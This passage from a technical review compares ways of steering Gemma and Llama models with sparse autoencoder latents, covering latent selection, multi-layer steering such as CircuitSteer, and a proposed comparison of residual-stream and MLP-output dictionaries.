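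They then clamped the chosen latents at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping the error term and tuning the value separately for each latent. On several forums, the scores were about as high as the LoRA result from *AxBench* but below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from simpler concepts. But the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed, which simpler labels alone would not explain.

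In this study, the output score helped only a little. Latents chosen by their match to tags steered better than random ones even without the score, and even under their old Neuronpedia descriptions. Perhaps a latent that fires throughout posts on a topic is already likely to represent something the model can write about, unlike one that responds to a single word. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that dictionaries with a higher L0 steered about as well as very sparse ones.

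Other work supports selecting latents by more than their correlation with the desired behaviour. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) argues for using gradients from the model's output to select latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and suggests including related latents whose directions are similar to a probe's.

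The reply to *AxBench* is correct that some SAE latents steer well and that poor selection hid this. But both studies improve their averages partly by leaving out latents that seem unpromising, and someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a good latent for that concept. For arbitrary concepts, the evidence is still stronger for prompting and fine-tuning.

### Steering at several layers

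If later layers undo an edit, one remedy is to repeat it at several layers. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) does this with residual latents at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and five layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It links latents in successive chosen layers if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder directions have a cosine above 0.10, then keeps the 30 links most specific to the target behaviour. At each layer, it averages the linked latents' directions and adds a multiple of the average to the residual stream.

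The team tried to reduce toxicity on two datasets, anger on a third and sycophancy on a fourth. It compared methods only where perplexity stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. *CircuitSteer* was the only method to achieve a reduction of at least 0.02 within those limits in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it had the largest reduction in three. Inference-time intervention, which edits the outputs of selected attention heads, had the largest reduction in four combinations but no valid result in three others.

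It is less clear whether the extra layers help. On sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method had a valid result. On sycophancy in Llama, a version limited to one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128), with almost normal perplexity. On toxicity in Llama, the two versions tied at 0.090, but perplexity was only 0.12 times normal, which can be a sign of repetitive text. Saadatinia and colleagues did not measure whether later layers restore the signal after a single edit, so the results don't establish that this restoration is why several edits sometimes work better.

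The side effects were fairly small. On harmless prompts, the method raised Gemma's median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4. Adding a difference-in-means vector at one layer instead raised it to between 41.8 and 46.0. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about three percentage points in both models.

Laptev and colleagues also found that edits across several layers worked better than editing only the latents they first selected. In one test they suppressed physics concepts in continuations of a sentence about theoretical physics and used GPT-4o-mini to rate the results for topic and coherence. When they promoted topics, editing several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. Their feature graphs include MLP-output and attention latents, but they don't report steering results separately for each site.

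### A direct test of the two sites

None of these studies steers with both residual and MLP-output latents under one protocol, and there may be no published comparison that does. The preference for the residual stream therefore rests on convention and reasoning about mechanism. Arad and colleagues list their restriction to residual latents as a limitation. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B with 16 residual latents from 16 different layers, although the suite it uses also has MLP-output dictionaries for every layer. Qwen's suite has only residual dictionaries, so it offers no choice of site.

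To compare the two sites directly for additive steering, researchers could take residual and MLP-output dictionaries of equal width and L0 from the same layer, choose latents for the same concepts by output score, and add their directions to the stream at the same lengths. Any difference in the results would then come from the directions. MLP-output latents might do well, particularly in early layers. A residual dictionary has to represent the identity of the current token, which the stream inherits from the embedding, and latents for single words seem to steer poorly. An MLP-output dictionary needs such latents only where the MLP writes that information again.

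A test of clamping would need text that already contains the concept, because the two sites differ most when earlier layers have already written part of the signal to the stream. Researchers could set the matching latents to zero at the residual stream, at one MLP output, and at every MLP output up to that layer. They could then measure how much of the concept remains in the generated text and how much the rest of the text deteriorates, to judge whether the larger residual edit is worth its side effects.

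Practitioners who steer by adding a vector can consider latents from both dictionaries. They can rank them all by output score, using the same vector length for each, and add whichever direction works best.
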